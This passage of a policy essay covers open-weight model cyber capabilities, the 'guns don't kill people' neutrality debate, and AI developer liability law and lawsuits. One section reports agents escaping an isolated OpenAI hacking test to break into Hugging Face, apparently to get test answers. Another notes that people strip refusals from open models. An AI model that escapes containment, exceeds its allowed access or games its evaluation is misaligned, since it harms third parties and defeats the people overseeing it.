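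Those figures may overstate how well the open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found open models 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8–10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, intentionally or not.

For hacking, the gap has been somewhat longer. AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026 trailed by 4–7 months, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The tests differ, so these results don't show that the gap widened again. When the frontier moves quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable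 open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

US policy has so far mostly left open models alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington considered banning them this summer but decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly didn't cover open ones. Defenders of open models argue that wide access makes everyone safer, as gun-rights advocates argue about guns.

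### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

A developer can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training, so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available AI could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

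| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably because Moonshot wanted the model to be good at programming, and a model that gets better at finding and repairing software faults also gets better at exploiting them. The cuts may also have come too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the cuts presumably affected only that later training and couldn't remove anything Kimi K3 had already learned.

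This kind of safeguard remains more effective than a refusal after a model is copied. If the model never learned the skill, its new owner has to teach it, which takes suitable data, expertise and some computing power. That still costs far less than training a model from scratch. An attacker who finds Kimi too weak can also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the same test, so one company's restraint does little unless its open-weight rivals do the same.

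### Which controls outlast a download?

| Control | Effect on a copy that somebody else runs | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks, monitoring and filters on a hosted model | None | Until somebody publishes a similar model, recently about three to seven months |
| Training the model to refuse | Little | Until the first person removes the refusals and shares the result |
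| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Some; Kimi lost about a tenth of its score | Until someone retrains the copy or publishes a stronger model |
| Controls on chips | None on existing models, but they can prevent or delay new ones | Perhaps five to ten years for a given ability, if the United States and China both take part |
| Safeguards outside the model, such as screening DNA orders or repairing software | Full, because they don't depend on which model an attacker uses | As long as people maintain them |

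A few months' delay before a capability becomes freely available can help if people use the time to strengthen their defenses. In April 2026, Anthropic let its partners use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. By September, Fasano and colleagues were describing GLM-5.3, which is free to download, as similarly strong at building complete attacks.

However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the repair reaches them. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backward from repairs that had been written but had not yet reached users. Defenders therefore benefit from a head start only if they get repairs onto people's machines before a capable open model arrives.

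After a government loses control of a gun design or an AI model, it can still regulate the physical supplies people need to do harm with it. A printed gun needs ammunition, which few people can make from scratch, and a virus designed with a model's help needs DNA and a laboratory. Regulating supplies does less to prevent cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer and a target with an unrepaired flaw.

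## Is the tool or the user responsible for the harm?

Controls on models, chips or laboratory supplies fall mostly on people who would never have hurt anyone. Opponents of gun control often object with the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people", and some opponents of AI regulation argue much the same about models. Taken literally, the slogan is hard to dispute, because no pistol has ever decided to shoot someone. It bears on the law only as part of a longer argument:

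1. A gun does nothing until a person uses it.
2. Only someone who can choose deserves blame.
3. So the blame for a shooting belongs to the shooter and not to the gun.
4. The law should restrict only people who deserve blame.
5. So the law should punish shooters and leave guns, gun makers and peaceful owners alone.

Steps 1 to 3 are roughly the *neutrality thesis*, the view that tools have no moral character, so only their users can deserve praise or blame. Step 4 draws a policy conclusion from that view, and people who repeat the slogan seldom defend this step.

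### Are tools neutral?

Most philosophers of technology reject the neutrality thesis, but many other people take it for granted. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Fry's example was GPS, which began as a military technology and now helps deliver pizzas.

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, is one of the few to have defended at length the thesis that technology is value-neutral. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), he defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, which moves them to act. Miller's reply, *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reduces Pitt's argument to two premises. The first is that if a tool contained a value in any interesting sense, people could find the value by examining the tool. The second is that they can't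 find it.

Pitt's example is the blueprint of a highway overpass. The blueprint shows the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in it marks the height as somebody's value and the depth as just engineering. People also see different values in the same object. A university's president may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees a route to a professional career. Engineers weigh cost against safety when they choose how to cast a concrete ceiling, but Pitt thinks it trivial to call the ceiling "value-laden" for that reason, because people weigh such things in every decision.

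The overpass was a dig at Langdon Winner, who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that the planner Robert Moses had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story. If it is true, the bridges kept excluding people long after Moses lost power, without any driver intending it. Winner's point is about these particular bridges, since an ordinary overpass excludes nobody.

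Winner also argued that some technologies favor a particular arrangement of power whatever their users want. A fairly clear example in AI is a company's choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights, which determines whether the company can cut users off, before anyone has typed a request. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg similarly argues in Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them.

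The French sociologist Bruno Latour rejected both "people kill people" and the opposing slogan, "guns kill people". In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour imagines an angry man who wants to injure somebody but isn't strong enough, so he picks up a gun. If he still only wants to injure, the gun has served as a tool, which fits the neutrality thesis. But he may now want to kill, an aim that neither he nor the gun had alone. Latour calls this change of goal "translation" and attributes the killing to a new agent, the person with the gun. The gun changes too, from a sporting gun into a weapon. Latour concludes that responsibility "must be shared among the various actants", his word for anything, human or not, that contributes to an action.

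This combines a claim about causes with a claim about responsibility. The causal claim is plausible for some people. According to an essay from Santa Clara University, people do the killing, but having a gun can gradually incline them toward it. Individual experience varies a lot, though. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in the military and felt as if it were a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, compared it to becoming a superhero and expected to pull the trigger sooner or later.

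The claim that a gun shares responsibility with its user is harder to accept, because a gun can't pay damages or take more care next time. The claim makes more sense if people share the responsibility. Latour notes that one could redescribe the gun as a commercial network, which consists of the people who make, advertise and sell guns.

Miller attacks both of Pitt's premises. A value can shape an object without most people noticing. City benches with bars between the seats stop homeless people from lying down, and few passers-by wonder why the bars are there. Someone who does wonder can usually work out the reason. Miller turns this into a test. An object embodies a value if three things are true:

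- its function serves that value
- it needs certain physical features to perform the function well
- those features have no other reasonable justification

The furnaces in Nazi death camps pass the test because their extra chambers made sense only for disposing of bodies on a huge scale. Miller responds to Pitt's charge of triviality by arguing that people can change their minds quickly, but a bridge or an old computer system keeps its designers' choices in effect for decades.

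Heyndels thinks several of Miller's arguments fail but agrees that tools can embody values. Heyndels argues that a tool is more than its metal and plastic because somebody made it for a purpose, which historians can often establish. Heyndels also points out that critics need only one counterexample to refute the thesis that tools *cannot* embody values. Refuting it leaves open whether any particular gun or AI model is neutral.

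By Miller's test, an ordinary hunting rifle doesn't embody a wish to murder, since hunters need it to be accurate and powerful. Some features of AI models meet the test for embodying a value more clearly than any feature of a rifle. Moonshot cut cyberattack material from Kimi's training for only one evident reason, which was to make misuse harder. Pitt could answer that the caution belongs to Moonshot's staff and that the model file contains only numbers. But those numbers make the model less useful to an attacker, whatever its current owner wants.

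### What follows for the law?

This dispute settles less than either side might hope. Even if Pitt is right that every tool is neutral, Pitt's reply that "You can't blame the machine" works against a shooter who claims that the gun made him do it, but it doesn't address a complaint about a manufacturer or a dealer, because these are people or companies run by people.

If a dealer sells a pistol to a man who has just said he will kill his wife, and the man then kills her, he is fully guilty of murder, but the dealer has also done something terrible. Blaming one of them doesn't make the other less responsible. Congress chose to give the gun industry its liability shield, and could have decided otherwise without contradicting the view that tools are morally neutral.

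A neutral tool can still be dangerous enough to regulate. A farmer can use dynamite to clear tree stumps and a murderer can use it to destroy a house, so a legislature that considers dynamite neutral may still require a license to buy it. The argument for control set out earlier depends on how grave the harm is and whether controls would prevent it, not on whether guns are evil. A license or a background check is a precaution, so it can apply to people who have done nothing wrong. Step 4 of the slogan's argument mistakenly treats every restriction as a punishment.

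Refuting the neutrality thesis, the claim that tools carry no values of their own, does not prove that a government should intervene. A bench with bars that keep people from lying down embodies a value, but a city could reasonably leave the choice of design to whoever buys its benches.

A better argument for step 4 is that rules for everyone take time, money and privacy from peaceful owners, so fairness requires a government to have a good reason for imposing them. That is right, but whether the reason is good enough depends on how many people the rule would save. Gun-rights advocates often add that a determined killer will find another weapon. If killers switched weapons, permit laws would increase non-gun homicides and leave total killings unchanged. Siegel found no clear change in non-gun homicides, which is some evidence against complete substitution.

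Miller still thinks the debate has practical effects, because weapons companies use the idea that technology is neutral to avoid responsibility, and engineers who believe it may never ask what their work is for. Pitt worries instead that blaming technology lets people excuse themselves. Both are right that people are tempted to shift responsibility, whether a shooter blames the gun or a gun maker blames the shooter.

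### The slogan applied to AI

Kevin Dallas, then chief executive of the software company Wind River, placed responsibility for AI's harms on its users in an opinion piece for The Hill, *Artificial intelligence is only as ethical as the people who use it*. He objected to the European Union's proposed AI law, which he thought treated AI as if it were already conscious and autonomous. "If a car crashes, we sanction the driver; we don't crush the car," he wrote. But regulators also make car companies fix dangerous brakes, and that doesn't require believing that cars are conscious.

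Dallas also wrote that developers need to build fairness, privacy and transparency into their tools. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a technology is only as good or bad as its users. If a developer fails to build fairness into a hiring program, a recruiter with the best intentions may still reject the wrong people.

*Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality* (Howell, 2024), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a hypothetical law that holds a carmaker responsible when a suicide bomber drives one of its cars into a market. The company could protect itself only by keeping control of every car it made, and society would lose most of the benefit of cars. Howell argues that AI rules have a similar effect when they require developers to anticipate risks, monitor how people use a model and be able to shut it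 down. Nobody could meet these duties and also publish a model for others to adapt.

This is a strong objection to requiring a permanent off switch, which an open-weight model can't have once other people hold copies. It is a weaker objection to requiring tests, since a developer can test a model before releasing it. The bomber is also a special case, because any car would have done and the car contributed nothing to the difficult part of the crime, which was making the bomb. If a model supplied the difficult part, its developer's choices would matter more. Howell concludes only that developers *alone* can't be responsible for *all* consequences, and few supporters of regulation would disagree.

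A related proposal is to regulate the uses of AI but not the models. Wheeler, the former head of the Federal Communications Commission, and the columnist in Communications of the ACM both argued for versions of it. This reaches further than blaming the user, though people sometimes treat the two as the same. A rule about how banks may use AI to judge loan applications applies to banks and the companies that sell them software, even when none of them means any harm. Regulating uses does little about a criminal who ignores the rules, or about a danger that arises before anyone outside the developer has used the model.

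### How far does a model differ from a gun?

Critics of the slogan say it doesn't fit AI in any case, because guns and AI differ too much. Several of these differences are real, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

People use AI models to write letters, check code and study for exams, and few of those uses could hurt anyone. Dallas also lists work on COVID vaccines and early warning of the pandemic. A gun's basic function is to fire a bullet with enough force to kill, even if its owner only shoots at paper targets. This difference counts against strict control of AI, because making models harder to get would deprive the public of more ordinary benefits than making pistols harder to get. Supporters of control can reply that many harmless uses don't limit how bad the worst use could be. They can also point out that a gun maker can't sell a pistol that works only at the shooting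 range, but a developer can block one kind of answer and leave the rest alone, as the programs for verified security researchers do.

The deployer of a hosted model can intervene while someone is misusing it, which the maker of Howell's car can't do once the car leaves the factory. This makes the deployer more responsible than a gun maker. But being able to read every conversation doesn't necessarily give a company a duty to do so, and constant surveillance would harm the many users with private but innocent questions. A developer that releases open weights gives up the ability to intervene, so it has even more reason to be careful before release.

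A gun adds force to a decision the shooter has made, while a model can help with the decision. It can suggest a plan, answer doubts and encourage someone who is wavering. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. If the allegation is true, Latour's idea of translation fits the chatbot better than it fits a gun, because the conversation would have changed what the teenager wanted.

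A defender of the slogan can reply that books, films and friends persuade people too, and that adults remain responsible for what they do with advice. That reply works well for a novel, whose author isn't addressing anyone in particular, but less well for a company whose product answers one distressed person in words that nobody else has read. The user may also be a child, and the law already protects children from some choices it leaves to adults.

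A model can replace skill as well. Lazzaro describes people who used Runway, an AI video tool, to put cartoon Minions into footage of real mass shootings so it would get past social media filters. Making the same videos with traditional editing software would have taken considerable skill and an expensive program, but Runway users only had to write a sentence.

Developers can't fully predict what their models will do, but they may still be responsible for harm of a kind they could have foreseen. Someone who walks a bear through a crowded market can easily foresee that it might bite someone, even without knowing whom. Heyndels argues that ignorance is sometimes culpable, and that the makers of new technologies for mass use have a particular duty to look for harmful consequences. A developer that tested its model thoroughly and missed something has a much better excuse than one that didn't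 test. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to test models and release them gradually, though it also means that even careful companies will sometimes fail.

### Harm that no user intended

The neutrality thesis seems natural partly because, for most of history, there was always some human to share in the praise or blame, as the philosopher John Danaher observes in an essay published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics. Danaher thought that technology could stop being neutral if it developed preferences of its own and acted on them. But AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, challenge the thesis even without such preferences, because they can cause harm that nobody wanted while pursuing an ordinary assignment.

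In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be after the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluation group, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Under both explanations, the agents were trying to do well on the test.

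Dallas had dismissed fears of AI takeover partly because a machine would not necessarily develop a human desire for power. But the agents that broke into another company in July did not need such a desire to do so.

OpenAI had developed the models, was running them and had set the task, and no customer had asked for the attack. The slogan "people kill people" relies on a distinction between the maker of a tool and its user, but here OpenAI was both. The closest equivalent with guns is a manufacturer whose bullets leave its own test range and hit a neighbor's house. The slogan wouldn't help that company, because the people who fired the guns would be its own staff.

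California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that the company knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it days later. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. In August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* had already announced that a coalition was pressing the company for answers.

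These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how California presents them. A company spokesperson said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident, and to its stronger safeguards.

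That defense can help either side. If every developer has the problem, a careful competitor might have suffered the same accident, and OpenAI looks less negligent. But OpenAI could also foresee a problem known throughout the industry. California has to reconcile its own claims, since it calls the models unpredictable and the attack foreseeable in its complaint. Both can be true, as the bear in the market shows. OpenAI may have had good reason to expect that some agents would try to get out without being able to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

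The state also objects that OpenAI tests models without safeguards that it builds into its public ones. This is less damning than it sounds, because testers often have to remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do. But the test environment then has to be secure enough to prevent the harm that the refusals would otherwise have prevented.

California is suing under its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders it seeks could matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. An order specifying how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests would resemble some conditions of the proposed AI licenses, but it would apply to only one company and come after the harm.

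### Dividing the responsibility

Intent, foresight and control are a better test of responsibility than a choice between the tool and the user, which leaves out too many people to settle cases like these. Anyone who intends a harm and helps to cause it is responsible for it. Someone who doesn't intend it is still partly responsible if they could have foreseen that kind of harm and taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk, but didn't. Foresight has to include what a company would have learned from proper testing, or companies could escape responsibility by not testing.

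The test gives different answers in four cases, of which the second is invented and the third follows the allegation about ChatGPT:

| Case | Who intended the harm? | Who could foresee it? | Who could have reduced the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man planning an explosion in Las Vegas asks ChatGPT about ammunition and fireworks | The man | OpenAI could foresee that some users would plan crimes, but had little reason to suspect this one | OpenAI could have refused to answer, but the information was online |
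| An extortionist attacks a hospital with an open-weight model after somebody else removed its refusals | The extortionist | The developer, and the person who removed the refusals | The developer before release; the other person before sharing the altered copy |
| A hosted chatbot encourages a distressed teenager toward suicide | Nobody at the company | The company, if it knew or should have known that long conversations could go this way | The company, during every conversation |
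| Agents escape from a test and break into Hugging Face | Nobody | OpenAI, if California is right about the warning signs | OpenAI, throughout |

The slogan is most convincing in the Las Vegas case. OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had warned the man against harmful or illegal activities, and if it had refused to answer, he could probably have found the same information with a few minutes of searching online. Nearly all the responsibility is his. His share would be smaller if ChatGPT had given him something he couldn't easily have found elsewhere, or if he had told it what he was planning.

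The extortionist in the hospital case is guilty, but the developer may also be at fault. That depends on whether it tested the model with its refusals removed, and on how much the model added to what attackers could already download. The developer bears little responsibility if it published a slightly improved version of a common model, but much more if it published the first freely available model able to carry out such an attack, even though it no longer controlled the copies by the time of the crime. Whatever the developer's share, the person who removed the refusals is still responsible for doing so, and the extortionist is still responsible for the attack.

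The chatbot case depends on evidence that only the company might have, such as its test results and earlier complaints. The company's control is clearest in this case, because it could have changed the model's behavior, ended the conversation or directed the teenager to help. A company that had taken all these steps and checked that they usually worked would bear much less responsibility than one that had never tested a long conversation with someone in distress.

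In the Hugging Face break-in, there was no guilty user to share the blame with OpenAI. If OpenAI had no serious warning and had isolated its tests as well as anyone knew how, the break-in was closer to an accident. It might still be fair for OpenAI to pay for the damage, since it chose to run the tests and Hugging Face did not. If OpenAI had seen agents escape before and carried on without fixing the problem, it was responsible, as any business is when it ignores a known danger.

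## When is a maker liable for a crime that a user commits?

A company is liable for a crime if a court can make it pay damages, and it can share responsibility for a crime without being liable. Gun makers can foresee that some of their pistols will reach criminals, and could be choosier about the dealers they supply, but a federal law usually protects them from victims' lawsuits. No such law protects AI companies. OpenAI faces dozens of suits over two school shootings, and has backed a state bill that would protect developers from suits over much bigger disasters.

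### The gun industry's shield

Starting in 1998, New Orleans, Chicago and about 30 other cities and counties sued gun companies to recover police and hospital costs. They accused the companies of supplying careless dealers and leaving out safety features. Courts threw out most of these suits, but the companies still had to pay lawyers, and some plaintiffs in other cases got money. In 2004 the rifle maker Bushmaster and a dealer agreed to pay $2.5 million to victims of the snipers who had killed ten people around Washington, DC. The snipers' rifle had gone missing from the dealer's shop.

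Congress responded in 2005 with PLCAA. It bars civil suits against licensed gun makers and sellers, and their trade associations, over harm that results from the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun. It applies in state and federal courts, and to demands for fines and court orders as well as damages. There are six exceptions, which allow a suit if:

- the supplier has a conviction for transferring a gun while knowing that someone would use it in a violent or drug crime
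- a seller gave a gun to someone it should have known was likely to misuse it (*negligent entrustment*), or was negligent because it broke a safety law
- a maker or seller knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, and this was a *proximate cause* of the harm, meaning one direct enough for the law to count
- a company broke a contract or warranty
- a defect in the gun injured someone during its intended or foreseeable use
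- the US Attorney General is enforcing federal gun laws

PLCAA's exception for defects doesn't apply when someone commits a crime by deliberately pulling the trigger, because the law treats that act as the only proximate cause of the harm. A murder victim's family therefore can't argue that the pistol should have had a lock that only its owner could open. In 2009 the Illinois Supreme Court applied this rule even to a 13-year-old who had shot a friend while believing the gun was unloaded.

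Most of the legal disputes have been over the exception for companies that knowingly break a law, which lawyers call the *predicate exception*. In 2012 a man murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. Families of nine of the dead and a surviving teacher sued in *Soto v. Bushmaster*. They argued that selling a military-style rifle to civilians at all was negligent entrustment, but the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected that argument. They also argued that Bushmaster's advertisements promoted the rifle for assaults on other people, and so broke the state's law against unfair trade practices.

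In March 2019 the court allowed that second claim, by four votes to three. The state law doesn't mention guns, but the majority held that it applied to the marketing of guns, as the exception requires. Insurers for Bushmaster's bankrupt parent company, Remington, settled for $73 million in 2022, so the families never had to prove at trial that the advertisements had influenced the killer. That would have been hard, because he hadn't bought the rifle.

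### Smith & Wesson and the test for helping a crime

Mexico used the same exception with a different argument. In 2021 it sued US gun companies, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling to straw buyers for the drug cartels. Helping someone else commit a crime, or *aiding and abetting*, is itself illegal, so Mexico argued that the companies had knowingly broken a law on gun sales. Mexico estimated that smugglers were bringing in more than $170 million worth of the companies' guns each year.

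The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* in June 2025. To aid and abet a crime, a company has to take part in it as something it wants to bring about, and act to make it succeed. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* sets out three principles that the Court used to apply this:

1. The help must relate to specific wrongful acts. A broader accusation needs "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".
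2. The company must usually have done something to help, and not just failed to prevent the crime.
3. Routine business that occasionally benefits a criminal is unlikely to count.

Mexico hadn't identified a specific illegal sale that a particular manufacturer had helped with. Manufacturers mostly sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, and the Court saw no good reason to think manufacturers keep track of what individual dealers do. It concluded that Mexico had described manufacturers as indifferent to illegal sales, which doesn't amount to helping with them.

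The lower court had imagined a manufacturer at the border that watches a dealer hand eight out of every ten guns to known cartel agents, then adjusts its advertising to suit the cartel and sends more guns. That conduct would probably still meet the Supreme Court's test, because the justices objected that Mexico's complaint didn't describe anything so definite. A Just Security article, whose author had signed a brief supporting Mexico, considers this a high bar for a plaintiff at such an early stage. The bar is high, because a plaintiff usually can't get a company's internal records until the judge lets the case proceed.

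States can make suits easier by passing new laws that fit the exception. A 2021 New York law requires gun companies to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their guns from criminals, and lets officials and individuals sue. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won't Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have used the law against makers of untraceable gun kits. The trade association NSSF and several manufacturers challenged the law. They argued that it conflicts with federal law, the Miami Herald reported. They have a point, because a duty to use reasonable controls is close to the ordinary negligence claim that PLCAA was meant to block.

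A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the law, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *NSSF v. James*. In *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James*, the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner reads this as a sign that states still have room to act. That may read too much into the denial, since the Court can decline a case without agreeing with the result. The industry had also challenged the law as a whole, before anyone enforced it, so a company can still argue that PLCAA protects it in a particular suit.

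### What would an AI shield cover?

The AI bill most often compared with PLCAA is Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. It would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It defines a developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million worth of compute.

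A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

SB 3444 differs from PLCAA in several ways:

- **Size of the harm.** PLCAA applies to a single injury. SB 3444 would protect developers only in disasters, so it wouldn't affect the suits over either of the shootings described below.
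- **Who caused it.** PLCAA covers crimes by other people. SB 3444 would also cover a model that, acting on its own, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had caused $1 billion in damage, OpenAI might have been able to use the shield even though no outsider was to blame.
- **Careless design.** PLCAA lets the owner of a badly made pistol sue if it explodes. SB 3444 would block even a claim about careless design, provided that the disaster was big enough and the developer hadn't been reckless, which roughly means ignoring a serious risk it knew about.
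- **What the company must do.** PLCAA doesn't ask gun makers to publish anything about safety. SB 3444 would, but as Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, points out, it has no measure for enforcing the published plan.

OpenAI told Wired that it supports the bill's approach because it reduces serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Two law professors interviewed by Munis were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities, so a test of intent or recklessness sets the bar "very low". Her comparison assumes that courts would put AI development in the same legal class as blasting with explosives, which they haven't done so far. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills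 that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

People in Illinois also seem to oppose exempting AI companies from liability. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes a campaigner whose group found that 90% of people there were against it. But the question, as the campaigner described it, left out the conditions a developer would have to meet to qualify.

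The bill has stalled. It went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. The rival SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, doesn't seem to have got much further. It would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection, and would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is for reporting risks to the state, not for protecting the company.

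Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). State officials will enforce it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the law gives private citizens no right to sue, so victims would still have to bring an ordinary claim such as negligence.

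The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 recommends that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers when a third party breaks the law with their models. This is closer to PLCAA than SB 3444 is, because it concerns other people's misconduct and sets no minimum harm. PLCAA specifies that it covers damages, fines and court orders, but the framework is not a drafted law, and "penalizing" could mean only fines or could include damages that a jury awards to a victim. The framework would also let states enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. If Congress copied that language, courts would have to decide whether an ordinary negligence suit enforces a general law or penalizes a developer for somebody else's crime.

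Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous product. Companies couldn't use their terms of service to make customers give up these rights.

| Law or proposal | Suits over a user's crime | When the company can still be liable | Status |
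|---|---|---|---|
| PLCAA | Mostly barred, whatever the size of the harm | Six exceptions, including knowingly breaking a law on gun sales | In force since 2005 |
| SB 3444 | Barred for very large harms | If it acted intentionally or recklessly, or didn't publish its safety documents | Back in committee since May 2026 |
| White House framework | States couldn't penalize the developer | Under general laws, such as those against fraud | A recommendation to Congress |
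| SB 3261 | Allowed | For serious harm to children, as well as under existing law | Sent to a Senate panel in February 2026; not enacted |
| AI LEAD Act | Allowed | For careless or defective design and inadequate warnings | Introduced in September 2025; not enacted |

### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The student charged in the shooting has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026.

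In the complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Joshi alleges that the student talked with ChatGPT for months and uploaded photographs of his guns, and that ChatGPT identified the guns and explained how to use them. Joshi argues that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that the student was planning an attack, but that ChatGPT either failed to connect them or was never designed to. Joshi also argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to stop such conversations and pass them to a human reviewer.

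OpenAI denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and didn't encourage anything illegal (Fortune, 2026). Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that the questions weren't obviously asked with murderous intent. That may be true of each question on its own, but Joshi's better argument is about the pattern across months of conversations.

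Joshi would also have to show that ChatGPT's answers made a difference. According to the complaint, the gunman used instructions for a shotgun that ChatGPT gave him minutes before the attack, but the shotgun failed to fire and he used a handgun instead. The shotgun advice is the most striking in the complaint, but it may have had little to do with the deaths. The advice about the handgun and about when the student union was busiest matters more to the case.

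OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss this suit and two others. It says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, which would defeat claims about defective products, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't shield the company either.

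Joshi also expects OpenAI to invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The complaint argues that it doesn't apply because ChatGPT writes its own answers. This argument is strong because Section 230 covers information that comes from someone else, and a chatbot's reply is usually more than a copy of something a user or website wrote.

Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, accusing ChatGPT of acting as an accomplice to the gunman in the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). In June the state also filed a civil suit, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn users of its dangers.

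### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The second group of suits concerns what OpenAI's employees knew. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, although some members of its safety team had urged it to. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't find out about until after the shooting.

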